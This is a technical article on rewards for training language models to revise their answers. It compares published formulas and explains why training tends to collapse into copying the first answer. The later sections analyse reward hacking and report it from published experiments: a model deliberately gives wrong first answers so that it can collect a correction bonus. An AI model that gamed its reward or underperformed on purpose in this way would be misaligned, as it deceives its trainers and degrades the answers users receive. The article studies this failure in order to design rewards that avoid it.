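# Reward design for improvement between a model's first and revised answers

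## Why rewarding correct answers does not by itself teach revision

Self-correction in large language models means that a model rereads its answer and writes a better one. Researchers call it intrinsic when the model gets no outside help, such as test results, a search engine or a person pointing out the mistake. They hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. Early attempts relied on prompting the model to check its work. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues critically surveyed these attempts in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces intrinsic self-correction in general tasks. Some apparent successes had used the correct answers during revision, and others had started from needlessly poor first answers.

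Reinforcement learning is the natural next method to try. The model answers twice, a program marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This produces models that answer better, but in most experiments so far they have not become better at revising.

### Two answers and a verifier

The standard version of the setting comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that introduced a method called SCoRe. The model reads a question and writes a first answer. It then receives a fixed instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, so it gives no hint about which is the case. The model then rereads everything and writes a revised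 answer.

In one of their examples, the model must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. In its first answer, the model multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 but miscalculates the remainder as 1. In its revised answer, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, gets 24, and finds the correct remainder, 3.

During training, a verifier marks each answer. For mathematics it compares the final result with a stored solution; for programming it runs tests. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mark on the first answer is r1, and the mark on the revised answer is r2. Once deployed, the model has no verifier and has to work out for itself whether its answer needs changing.

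The marks change the model through a policy-gradient update ("policy" is the field's word for the model under training). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the update to one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(answer | question)

Here π(answer | question) is the probability that the model gives this answer to this question, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the model's weights to make the answer more likely. The advantage A is how much better the answer scored than a baseline. Training makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

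A common baseline is the average score of the other answers the model sampled for the same question. An answer's advantage is its score minus this baseline. If three of eight answers are right, a right answer scores 1 and the other seven average 2/7, so its advantage is +5/7. A wrong answer scores 0 and the other seven average 3/7, so its advantage is −3/7. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the simpler algorithms, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of which reasoning steps made the answer right or wrong.

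Most versions add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and lowers the reward as the new model's outputs drift from the copy's. Kumar and colleagues apply a light KL penalty throughout. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning models omit it.

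### Four outcomes, five measures

A pair of answers can turn out in four ways: right then right, wrong then right, right then wrong, or wrong then wrong. The middle two are flips. Take 100 questions, of which the model gets 60 right at first:

| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| First answer wrong | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

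Kumar and colleagues report five measures, and all of them can be read off such a table. The accuracy of the first answer is 60% and that of the revised answer 63%. The difference between them is 3 points. The wrong-to-right flip rate is 9% and the right-to-wrong flip rate 6%. The 54 questions that the model gets right both times count towards both accuracies and cancel when one subtracts, which leaves an identity:

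revised accuracy − first accuracy = wrong-to-right rate − right-to-wrong rate

In the example, 63 − 60 = 9 − 6. The difference alone doesn't show how many answers the model repaired or spoiled. A model that repairs three answers and spoils none gains 3 points, and so does one that repairs 23 and spoils 20, though the two would suit different uses. The difference also doesn't show whether the first answers were good. Kamoi and colleagues therefore insist that a fair test start from "best-possible initial responses", since a careless first answer leaves easy mistakes for revision to fix.

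Flip rates also depend on the denominator. Kumar and colleagues divide by all questions. Others divide by only the answers that could have flipped, which turns the example's 9% into 22.5% (9 out of 40) and its 6% into 10% (6 out of 60). *REIN* (2026), which trains a model both to reflect on a draft and to abstain, uses the second method. It reports that the model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). As shares of all drafts, these are about 2.6% and 0.7%.

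Before a model is trained to revise, revision can make its answers worse. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of 2024, on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Its first answers were right 52.6% of the time and its revised answers 41.4%. Revision corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%. A designer who starts from this model therefore starts from one that scores higher on these problems when it keeps its first answers. Revision did help the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where its score rose from 53.7% to 56.7% with no special training.

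### How training ends in repetition

Suppose the reward is only r2, the score for the revised answer. A model that gets 55 of 100 training questions right at first and 70 right after revision receives a total reward of 70. So does a model that gets 70 right at first and repeats every answer unchanged. Rewarding both answers, with r1 + r2, favors the model that repeats its answers. It receives 140, while the model that revises receives 125.

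Kumar and colleagues use the term "behavior collapse" for the copying result, in which the trained model gives its best first answer and then repeats it. "Non-correcting collapse" is a more exact name, because the model keeps its ability to answer.

The reward is compatible with either model, so something else must explain why training tends to produce the one that copies. Part of the explanation is that the model revises badly at the start. The earlier example of eight samples, three of them right, shows this if each sample is now a full pair of answers and the mark is r2. In four samples the model repeated its first answer, and two of those were right. In the other four it rewrote the answer, and one was right. The advantages of the four repeats add up to +4/7 and those of the four rewrites to −4/7, so the update makes repeating more likely. The reward doesn't penalize rewriting itself,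 but rewriting scored below average, as it would for any model with the MATH figures above.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, give the same explanation for a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. Their setting is easier than the intrinsic one because the model sees an image of what its first program drew. Even so, when they rewarded only the final program, the model repeated its first program in 46.9% of cases and improved the chart in 3.4%. Before this training, its revisions of charts that already rendered had made them slightly worse on average. Changing the program therefore tended to lower the reward, and the model learned to repeat its first program instead.

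Repeating the first answer then becomes self-reinforcing, because an update can strengthen only what the model has sampled. Once the model mostly repeats itself, few of its samples change from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the occasional successful repair has little effect on the update compared with the rest of the batch. Kumar and colleagues tracked how often the revised answer differed from the first during ordinary two-answer training and found that the model quickly learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time.

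Meanwhile the model keeps getting better at the questions, and this tilts the bet further. Write p for the accuracy of the first answer, a for the chance that a rewrite repairs a wrong answer, and b for the chance that it spoils a right one. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones gains by rewriting only if

(1 − p) × a > p × b

When half of the first answers are right (p = 0.5), revision raises accuracy if the model is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. At p = 0.9, it must be more than nine times as likely, because there are nine right answers for every wrong one. A model that could tell right answers from wrong ones could avoid this trade-off by rewriting only the wrong ones. That judgement is most of what designers mean by self-correction, but a model has little chance to learn it while it copies its first answers.

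Kumar and colleagues also argue that a large network can memorise the answers to the training questions, which leaves nothing to correct. They compare this with a problem in meta-learning (training a system to learn new tasks from a few examples), where a network that can memorise all its training tasks never learns to use the examples. In their view, only the strategy of revising answers carries over to new problems.

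Training on single answers improves first answers to new problems, but it doesn't teach the model to improve them on a second look. In this experiment, training a Gemini model on single answers only raised its first-answer accuracy on held-out MATH problems from 52.6% to 61.8%, but its revised answers scored 59.4%. The full SCoRe method, which adds a progress bonus and other measures to prevent collapse, reached 60.0% on first answers and 64.4% on revised ones with the same model. That is 2.6 points above the best first-answer score. The gain is worth having, though it is much smaller than the 23-point rise in revised accuracy over the untrained model, most of which came from better first answers and from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones.

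A second answer also takes computing time that could be used for an independent attempt. Kumar and colleagues compared these two uses too, with majority voting over 32 answers per problem. Accuracy rose by 7.4% when all the answers were independent, and by 10.5% when half were revisions.

### What the experiments found

The most direct evidence for collapse is a training run by Kumar and colleagues that should have favoured revision. They rewarded only the revised answer and trained the model only on that part of each episode, expecting the gap between first-answer and revised-answer accuracy to widen. Both accuracies rose, but the gap did not widen. The same weights produce both answers, so whatever the model learned about solving a problem on the second attempt was also available on the first.

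Training the model to imitate corrections worked no better than rewarding correct answers. The same researchers paired wrong answers with correct ones and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the pairs, after which revision raised its score by 1.8 points. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes, the model scored 55.0% both before and after revision, and both flip rates were zero. Non-correcting collapse can therefore occur without reinforcement learning.

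Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. Each response contained both a first and a revised answer, separated by a special marker. With a reward of 1 for a correct revised answer and 0 otherwise, the two answers stayed nearly identical in accuracy throughout training.

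Training cannot reinforce corrections that the model never makes, so the Octopus paper measures how often they occur. The tests used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which had already had reinforcement learning for reasoning. When the word "Wait" was appended to its answers to prompt a second look, the model changed wrong answers to right ones in 0.3% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 0.2%, and accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.9%. Appending "Alternatively" produced no corrections and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. During reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged self-correction, the correction rate still stayed below 1%. At a rate of 0.3%, sampling eight responses per question yields one correction for roughly every forty questions. Octopus creates more examples by joining wrong first answers to right revised answers that the model wrote in other attempts at the same question.

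*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that even reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, seldom change an answer when they appear to reconsider it. The paper examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and located every point at which a candidate answer appeared. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

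Their training experiment is perhaps stronger evidence. They fine-tuned two smaller models on solutions that contained either one candidate answer or six, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on six-answer solutions scored 4.05 points higher, and 3.75 of those points came from the first candidate. Training on solutions with more rechecking therefore mainly improved the models' first answers.

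*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that the checks DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made after an initial answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting their formatting.

Training on single answers may even make a model less likely to change its answers than it was before. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the resulting models as "effective solvers but poor revisers". On questions that such a model failed five turns in a row, it gave the same wrong answer in nearly 70% of cases. Similarly, after Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on single chart programs, more than 80% of the second programs repeated the first.

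Smaller studies are consistent with this. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models with weak Korean reasoning, then gave them problems they had previously got wrong, along with their wrong solutions. The models did not learn to correct themselves in Korean. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) asked an untrained model to review answers it had settled on after hearing an argument against them, and it kept 95% of them. Across nine benchmarks, the review raised Qwen3-8B's average from 50.0% to 50.1% and lowered Gemma-2 9B's from 19.9% to 18.2%.

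These settings differ considerably. A pause inside a chain of thought differs from a separate revised answer, and an instruction to try again hints that something was wrong. In all of them, the reward or the set of examples favours correct answers but places no particular value on correcting a wrong one. None of them shows that models cannot learn to revise. The model in *REIN* corrected nearly four answers for each one it changed from right to wrong, and SCoRe ended with 5.8% of problems corrected and 1.4% changed from right to wrong.

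### The designer's problem

If r2 alone rewards copying the first answer as much as repairing it, a designer can add a bonus for revised answers that beat the first. But the model writes both answers, and it can earn the bonus for a wrong-to-right flip only if its first answer is wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the resulting exploit, which they have observed in their own training code: "degrade the first answer so that there is always something to correct". The designer therefore has to encourage revision without giving the model a reason to write bad first answers.

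## Writing a payment for each of the four outcomes

A reward that depends only on the verifier's two marks can be written as a reward table of four payments, one each for wrong-to-right, right-to-right, wrong-to-wrong and right-to-wrong. Lists of four payments below keep this order. Designers usually publish a formula instead, with terms named "progress" or "effectiveness", and the formulas are hard to compare until someone works out the payments. Some rewards that look unrelated have nearly the same table. In one case, two papers give different tables for what is supposed to be the same reward.

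### From a formula to four numbers

Any reward computed from the two marks fits the form

R = c0 + c1 × r1 + c2 × r2 + c3 × r1 × r2

because four coefficients are enough to produce any four payments. The payment for wrong-to-wrong is c0. Wrong-to-right pays c2 more than that, right-to-wrong pays c1 more, and c3 adjusts the payment for right-to-right. Conditions, maxima and squares add nothing new. Paying for the better of the two answers, for instance, is r1 + r2 − r1 × r2, or 1, 1, 0 and 1.

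Training compares each sample with other samples for the same question, so adding the same amount to all four payments leaves every advantage unchanged. Multiplying all four by the same positive number changes only the strength of the KL penalty relative to the payments. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, removes even that effect because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The choices that matter are therefore the order of the payments and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

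The published rewards discussed here also have c3 = 0. After dropping the constant and dividing by c2, each of them becomes

r2 + k × r1

and they differ only in k, the weight on the first answer relative to the revised one. Wrong-to-right pays 1 and right-to-right pays 1 + k. If k is positive, the best outcome is to be right both times. If k is negative, a repaired answer earns more than an answer that never needed repair. A negative k is what makes a reward a bonus for wrong-to-right flips, and it is also what can make a wrong first answer profitable, which the next section examines.

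### The published formulas

Rewarding only the final answer gives 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the four outcomes, so k = 0. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this reward for a model that alternates solutions with written checks of them. The model gets +1 if its last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. With two solutions, the values are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which is the same reward doubled and lowered by 1.

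The difference r2 − r1 is the most direct way to reward improvement. It gives 1, 0, 0 and −1, so k = −1. A model gets a reward of 0 whether it is right twice on every question or wrong twice on every question. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, considered this reward and rejected it because a model can increase the difference by lowering r1.

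Kumar and colleagues keep the ordinary payments and add the difference as a progress bonus. In the second stage of SCoRe, the first answer earns r1 and the revised answer earns r2 + α(r2 − r1), with α = 10. The two together earn

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 + α) × r2 + (1 − α) × r1 = 11 × r2 − 9 × r1

The summed reward is therefore 11 for wrong-to-right, 2 for right-to-right, 0 for wrong-to-wrong and −9 for right-to-wrong. Dividing by 11 gives k = −0.82, which is close to the plain difference. The sum is useful for comparing designs, but neither answer receives it in SCoRe. A later section discusses how much splitting the reward between the answers matters.

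They added the bonus because r1 + r2 alone still lets the model collapse into repeating its first answer. The bonus is zero whenever the two marks agree, so it affects only flips. They also write that α should ideally be larger than 1, and the summed formula suggests why. At α = 1 the r1 terms cancel, leaving 2 × r2, which rewards only the final answer. Below 1, right-to-right earns the highest reward, and wrong-to-right overtakes it only when α exceeds 1. An appendix describes a run with α = 1 that collapsed just as ordinary two-answer training does, which fits this arithmetic. But that run also credited the first answer with part of the later reward, so it does not isolate the effect of α. They used α = 10 for both mathematics and programming without explaining why they chose that value.

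Cho and colleagues call their own method CoCoS. They train models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write programs, with a formula that covers any number of answers. For two answers it reduces to

γ × r1 + (r2 − r1) = r2 − (1 − γ) × r1

so their setting γ controls k directly (k = γ − 1). At γ = 0 the reward is the plain difference, at γ = 1 it is the final answer only, and at γ = 2 it is r1 + r2. They tried all three. With γ = 0 the model often lowered r1, with γ = 1 the two answers became nearly the same and the model did not learn to correct itself, and with γ = 2 training was unstable. They settled on γ = 0.5 as a balance between a good first answer and a useful revision, which gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their main runs replace the marks with the share of tests that a program passes. The four payments describe exactly a second version, which they trained with right-or-wrong marks.

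Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, propose SCOP, a method in which the model writes an answer, a critique of it and a correction. A right first answer earns 1. A right correction earns 1 + α whether or not the first answer was right, so the bonus α is not specific to flips. The rewards are therefore 1 + α for wrong to right, 2 + α for right to right, 0 for wrong to wrong and 1 for right to wrong. Here k = 1/(1 + α), which stays positive however large α becomes, so raising α moves the reward towards counting only the final answer but never beyond that point. The critique earns a separate reward based on how many of the corrections sampled after it are right.

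### Which answer SRPO scores

The reward with two versions comes from *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to answer questions about images. Each response contains a first solution, a reflection on it and a second solution. An "effectiveness" term gives 0.5 for correcting a wrong solution, 0.25 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice and −0.25 for replacing a right solution with a wrong one. This equals 0.5 × r2 − 0.25 × r1, half the values in the CoCoS table. The reward also includes an accuracy term worth 0.5. Whether a correction earns more than being right twice depends on which solution the accuracy term scores.

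The paper's formula awards the 0.5 if the "first solution" matches the stored answer, and the accompanying text gives the same account: the term is there to make the first solution correct. The total is then

0.5 × r2 − 0.25 × r1 + 0.5 × r1 = 0.5 × r2 + 0.25 × r1

which pays 0.5, 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Right-to-right pays best, and k is +0.5.

The Octopus paper (Ding et al.) attributes a different table to SRPO: 1.0 for wrong-to-right, 0.75 for right-to-right, 0 for wrong-to-wrong and −0.25 for right-to-wrong. These payments equal r2 − 0.25 × r1, which results if the accuracy term scores the second solution. The payments for right-to-right and wrong-to-wrong are the same in both versions because both solutions have the same mark. Wrong-to-right gains 0.5, which moves it above right-to-right, and right-to-wrong loses 0.5, which moves it from above wrong-to-wrong to below it.

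The *SRPO* project page mentions only "answer correctness", so it doesn't show which reward was used. The paper explicitly defines a reward that makes right-to-right the best outcome, but only the training code could show whether the experiments followed that definition. Ding and colleagues trained a model with their version, r2 − 0.25 × r1, and found that it began to give wrong first answers. Their result is evidence against that version but not against the printed reward, under which a repaired answer always earns less than an answer that was right from the start.

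Wan and colleagues explain the reward's general shape but not its specific amounts. They wanted the model to use reflection as a tool rather than "as a formality", and they kept a reward for the first solution so that its reasoning would continue to improve. The total reward also includes up to 0.75 for correct formatting and up to 0.1 for suitable length. The length reward is too small to change the order of the outcomes, whose rewards are 0.25 apart.

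### The common table

| Reward | Formula | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-right | Wrong-to-wrong | Right-to-wrong | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | r2 − r1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| SCoRe, α = 10, summed | 11 × r2 − 9 × r1 | 11 | 2 | 0 | −9 | −0.82 |
| CoCoS, γ = 0.5 | r2 − 0.5 × r1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| SRPO, according to Ding and colleagues | r2 − 0.25 × r1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
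| Final answer only | r2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2R, last solution only | 2 × r2 − 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| SCOP, answers only | (1 + α) × r2 + r1 | 1 + α | 2 + α | 0 | 1 | 1/(1 + α) |
| SRPO, as printed | 0.5 × r2 + 0.25 × r1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Both answers | r2 + r1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In every row, a right revised answer earns the same amount more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right or wrong. In SCoRe the difference is 11 in both cases, since the reward rises from 0 to 11 after a wrong first answer and from −9 to 2 after a right one. Once the first answer exists, none of these rewards favours repairing a wrong answer over preserving a right one. A designer who wants different incentives for the two needs the product term, c3, which all of these rewards leave out.

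The weight k has its effect when training compares pairs that began differently. Suppose the model samples eight pairs for one question. Five are right both times, one is a wrong-to-right repair and two are wrong both times. If each pair receives a single combined reward, and the baseline is the average of the other seven, the advantages are:

| Reward | Repaired pair | Each pair right twice | Each pair wrong twice |
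|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.86 |
| CoCoS, γ = 0.5 | +0.64 | +0.07 | −0.50 |
| SCoRe, α = 10, summed | +9.57 | −0.71 | −3.00 |
| SRPO, as printed | −0.04 | +0.25 | −0.61 |

Rewarding the final answer gives the repair no more weight than any of the five pairs that were right both times. CoCoS gives it nine times as much. With SCoRe's summed rewards, the repair dominates the update and the five pairs fall below the baseline, so training would make them less likely even though both answers in each pair were correct.

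With the printed SRPO reward, the successful repair falls slightly below the baseline because five pairs with higher rewards raise the average above 0.5. The same repair would score well above average on a question the model usually gets wrong, so this reward encourages correction mainly on hard questions. That may be sensible, although Wan and colleagues do not present it as an aim.

### What the bonus bought

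The best measurement of the progress bonus's effect comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used SCoRe to train a model on MATH with and without the bonus, keeping the preparatory first stage the same. First-answer accuracy was 60.0% in both cases, and revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the bonus and 2.6 points without it.

The difference of 1.8 points is nine problems out of 500. If the two models disagreed on about 50 problems, chance would produce a gap with a standard deviation of about seven problems, before counting any variation between training runs. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The comparison also omits flip rates, so the extra nine problems could come from fixing more wrong answers, spoiling fewer right ones, or both. On HumanEval, the full method gained 12.2 points through revision, but the paper reports no HumanEval run without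 the bonus.

Most of SCoRe's improvement did not need the bonus. Before training, revision lowered the model's score by 11.2 points. After training with the full method, revision raised it by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6. Training without the bonus produced a gain of 2.6 points, an improvement of 13.8. Training with the bonus but without the preparatory stage produced a gain of 2.2 points.

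Two other papers changed only the reward, and both show the results as training curves. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, the model failed to learn self-correction at γ = 1 but learned it at γ = 0.5. With the final setting, the accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, rose from 45.0% for first programs to 54.2% for revised ones. Revision fixed 11.0% of the programs and broke 1.8%. The version with right-or-wrong marks rose from 45.0% to 51.2%. Without final accuracies for γ = 1, it is unclear how much of these sizeable gains came from subtracting half of r1.

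Ding and colleagues got a much worse result. They trained the same model with the same data and algorithm under two rewards, r2 and r2 − 0.25 × r1. Rewarding r2 alone left the two answers almost equally accurate. With the second reward, after about 200 training steps, the model deliberately gave wrong first answers and then made trivial corrections. Training then became unstable, and the model's reasoning got weaker overall. Their k was closer to zero than that of CoCoS or SCoRe, so a small bonus isn't necessarily safe. Their final method uses the same table but changes which parts of the response the reward trains.

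Wan and colleagues' ablation removes the whole effectiveness term, which includes the flip bonus and every other reward that depends on whether the second solution is correct. Without this term, the average over five benchmarks fell from 53.5 to 52.0. The remaining reward is 0.5 × r1, which is 0.5 if the first solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The 1.5-point drop therefore measures the effect of rewarding the second solution at all. To test the flip bonus alone, the ablation would have had to keep a reward for r2 and remove only the part that distinguishes repaired answers from preserved ones.

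Another comparison in the same paper suggests that rewards of this kind do little by themselves. Ordinary GRPO averaged 49.8, while a variant with two consecutive rounds of thinking and a reward modelled on the effectiveness term reached 50.3. Full SRPO reached 53.5, but it also includes an explicit reflection step and fine-tuning on about 10,000 reflection examples written with help from a stronger model. Without that fine-tuning, it averaged 51.2.

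Ding and colleagues got a less favourable result when they used SRPO to train a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on their own data. The model averaged 68.3 over seven benchmarks, against 69.1 when trained using GRPO with the same number of samples per question. They presumably used the reward table that they attribute to SRPO, in which case the reward differed as well as the model.

In SCOP, the ablation called "reward shaping" removes the reward for the critique but keeps the bonus for a successful correction. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 73.2% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.8% to 64.2% with DeepSeek-Math-7B. These large drops reflect the effect of removing the critique reward, not the effect of the correction bonus.

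Bao and colleagues' other measurements are more informative here, because their table gives right-to-right the highest reward. Revision raised the accuracy of the Qwen model trained with this table from 71.3% to 76.6%, correcting 11.7% of answers and spoiling 6.4%. (Elsewhere the paper gives a final accuracy of 78.6% for what appears to be the same test.) In their own run of SCoRe on this model, accuracy rose 2.7 points, compared with 2.5 for REFT, a method that rewards only outcomes. On the DeepSeek model, SCoRe gained 1.3 points and REFT gained 1.5. The methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the bonus, but a model can evidently learn to revise under a table that gives a larger reward for being right from the start.

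S2R supports this with a reward that has no flip bonus. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 3,100 examples of solutions, checks and corrections, then rewarded only the last solution. The rate at which the model turned wrong answers right rose from 6.5% to 13.6%, and the rate at which it turned right answers wrong fell from 2.0% to 1.0%.

They also tried giving a reward of +1 or −1 for every solution and every check. This gave a repair rate of 12.2% and a spoiled-answer rate of 1.5%, both slightly worse than with the simpler reward for the last solution. With a weaker model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, rewarding the last solution left the repair rate almost unchanged (20.0% before, 19.6% after) and reduced spoiled answers from 8.4% to 3.9%. Rewarding every step raised repairs to 22.2% and reduced spoiled answers to 5.4%.

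These results seem to conflict with the collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw when they rewarded only the revised answer. The difference is probably due to the starting point. Ma and colleagues' model had already learned to check its solution and try again only when the check failed, so reinforcement learning had successful corrections to strengthen. If a model rarely corrects its wrong answers, even a large reward for doing so will have little effect.

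## Testing whether the reward pays for a wrong first answer

Once a model has learned to correct its mistakes, a reward with a negative k can give it an incentive to make them. A first answer is sabotaged when it is worse than the model could give, and the model gives it because training rewarded the later correction. The term doesn't imply conscious intent. A designer can check a reward for this incentive before training, using only four reward values and two probabilities.

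### What the exploit needs

The exploit works only if the verifier cannot distinguish an honest error from a planted one, meaning a deliberate error on a question the model could have answered correctly. A verifier that only compares final answers or runs tests cannot make this distinction. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the model had to write a Python function that detects duplicates in a list, and the prompt included tests that call a function named test_duplicate. The first program had the right logic but named the function contains_duplicate, so it failed every test. The revised program used the right name and passed. Cho and colleagues present this as a naming mistake that the model corrected, and it probably was. But a model that had learned to plant errors could easily plant this one, and it would receive the same reward of 1 for the pair, compared with 0.5 for using the right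 name at once.

The model also needs some influence over its first answer, which it has whenever training changes the probabilities of that answer's tokens.

Finally, the wrong first answer must receive some of the credit for the correction. This happens under whole-episode credit, where one combined reward for the pair makes every token in both answers more or less likely. When a pair with a wrong first answer and a correct revision scores above the baseline, the update makes both answers more likely. Cho and colleagues train this way, multiplying the gradients of both programs by a single number. The calculations below all assume whole-episode credit.

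### Comparing the two expected payments

Take a question that the model can answer correctly. Let s be the chance that it ends with a right answer after planting an error, and h the chance that it keeps a right first answer when it revises. (The letter k already stands for the weight on the first answer.) A planted error pays when

s × wrong-to-right + (1 − s) × wrong-to-wrong > h × right-to-right + (1 − h) × right-to-wrong

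The left side is the average payment for starting wrong, and the right side is the average payment for starting right. If the model never spoils a right answer, h is 1 and the condition becomes a threshold on s:

s > (right-to-right − wrong-to-wrong) ÷ (wrong-to-right − wrong-to-wrong)

The threshold for the summed SCoRe reward is 2 ÷ 11, so planting an error raises the expected reward if the model repairs it more than 18% of the time. If the reward for right-to-right is at least as high as for wrong-to-right, the threshold is 1 or higher and planting an error can't raise the expected reward.

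For a reward of the form r2 + k × r1, starting wrong earns s on average and starting right earns h + k, so the reward favors a wrong first answer when s > h + k. The table gives the threshold for a model that keeps all its right answers and for one that keeps 70% of them. These thresholds are calculated from the formulas, not measured, and the SCoRe row is hypothetical because SCoRe never gives both answers the summed reward.

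| Reward | k | Threshold on s, h = 1 | Threshold on s, h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | −1 | any s above 0 | always pays |
| SCoRe, α = 10, summed | −0.82 | 0.18 | always pays |
| CoCoS, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| SRPO, according to Ding and colleagues | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Final answer only | 0 | never pays | 0.70 |
| SRPO, as printed | +0.5 | never pays | never pays |
| Both answers | +1 | never pays | never pays |

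"Always pays" means that a wrong first answer earns more than a right one even if the model never corrects it. The last column is realistic for a model at the start of training. Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept about 70% of its right answers on MATH. Under the summed SCoRe reward, a right first answer from this model would earn 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 9 = −1.3 on average, while two wrong answers would earn 0. The large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one would therefore encourage the model to give wrong first answers.

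Even the final-answer reward has a threshold in that column. A model that changes 30% of its right first answers to wrong ones would get more reward by starting with a wrong answer, if it could then correct that answer more than 70% of the time. But it can increase its reward much more easily by leaving its right answers alone, and it learns this quickly in ordinary training.

### Which repair rate to use

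A designer might substitute the model's measured repair rate for s, though the two may differ. The model trained with SCoRe repaired 14.5% of its wrong answers on MATH, just below the 0.18 threshold, and about 32% on HumanEval. Cho and colleagues' Qwen model repaired 20% of its wrong programs on MBPP, well below 0.5.

These rates come mostly from honest errors on questions the model found difficult. A planted error occurs on a question the model can solve, possibly after it has worked out the solution, so s can be close to 1 even when the measured repair rate is low. A safe design should therefore be tested at s = 1, where it fails if going from wrong to right earns a higher reward than staying right. Every reward with a negative k fails this test.

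The thresholds also assume that the model's honest first answer would certainly be right. When the model is less sure, sabotage can increase its expected reward at a lower s, because it can write a throwaway first answer and save its real attempt for the revision. Suppose that a real attempt succeeds half the time, and that when revising, the model keeps all its right answers and repairs 10% of its honest errors. Under the SRPO table as Ding and colleagues give it, making the real attempt first earns an average of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.425. Saving it for the revision earns 0.5, even though s is only 0.5. Sabotage gives a higher reward until the model can repair a quarter of its honest errors. A flip bonus may therefore be most dangerous for a model that solves problems well but revises badly.

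### How training finds the exploit without foresight

Sampling during training produces random mistakes, and the update reinforces those that happened to end in a high reward, so the model doesn't need to work out any of this. The table below shows three groups of eight samples for one question, scored with the same SRPO rewards (1, 0.75, 0 and −0.25). The baseline for each sample is again the average reward of the other seven.

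| Eight sampled pairs | Each repaired pair | Each pair right twice | Each pair wrong twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right twice, 2 repaired, 1 wrong twice | +0.32 | +0.04 | −0.82 |
| 4 right twice, 4 repaired | +0.14 | −0.14 | – |
| 7 right twice, 1 repaired | +0.25 | −0.04 | – |

In the first group, each repaired pair has nine times the advantage of a pair that was right twice. Right first answers still gain overall, with a combined advantage of +0.18 across the five of them. The three wrong first answers total −0.18 because the unrepaired one has a large negative advantage. The model repaired two of the three, a rate of 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.75.

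In the second group, the model repaired all four wrong first answers. Every pair ended with a right answer, but the four pairs that began right now have a negative advantage, so the update makes right first answers less likely. The sampled repair rate is above the threshold. In general, an update favours wrong first answers when the pairs that began wrong earned a higher average reward than the pairs that began right. This is the inequality above with the sample's frequencies in place of s and h.

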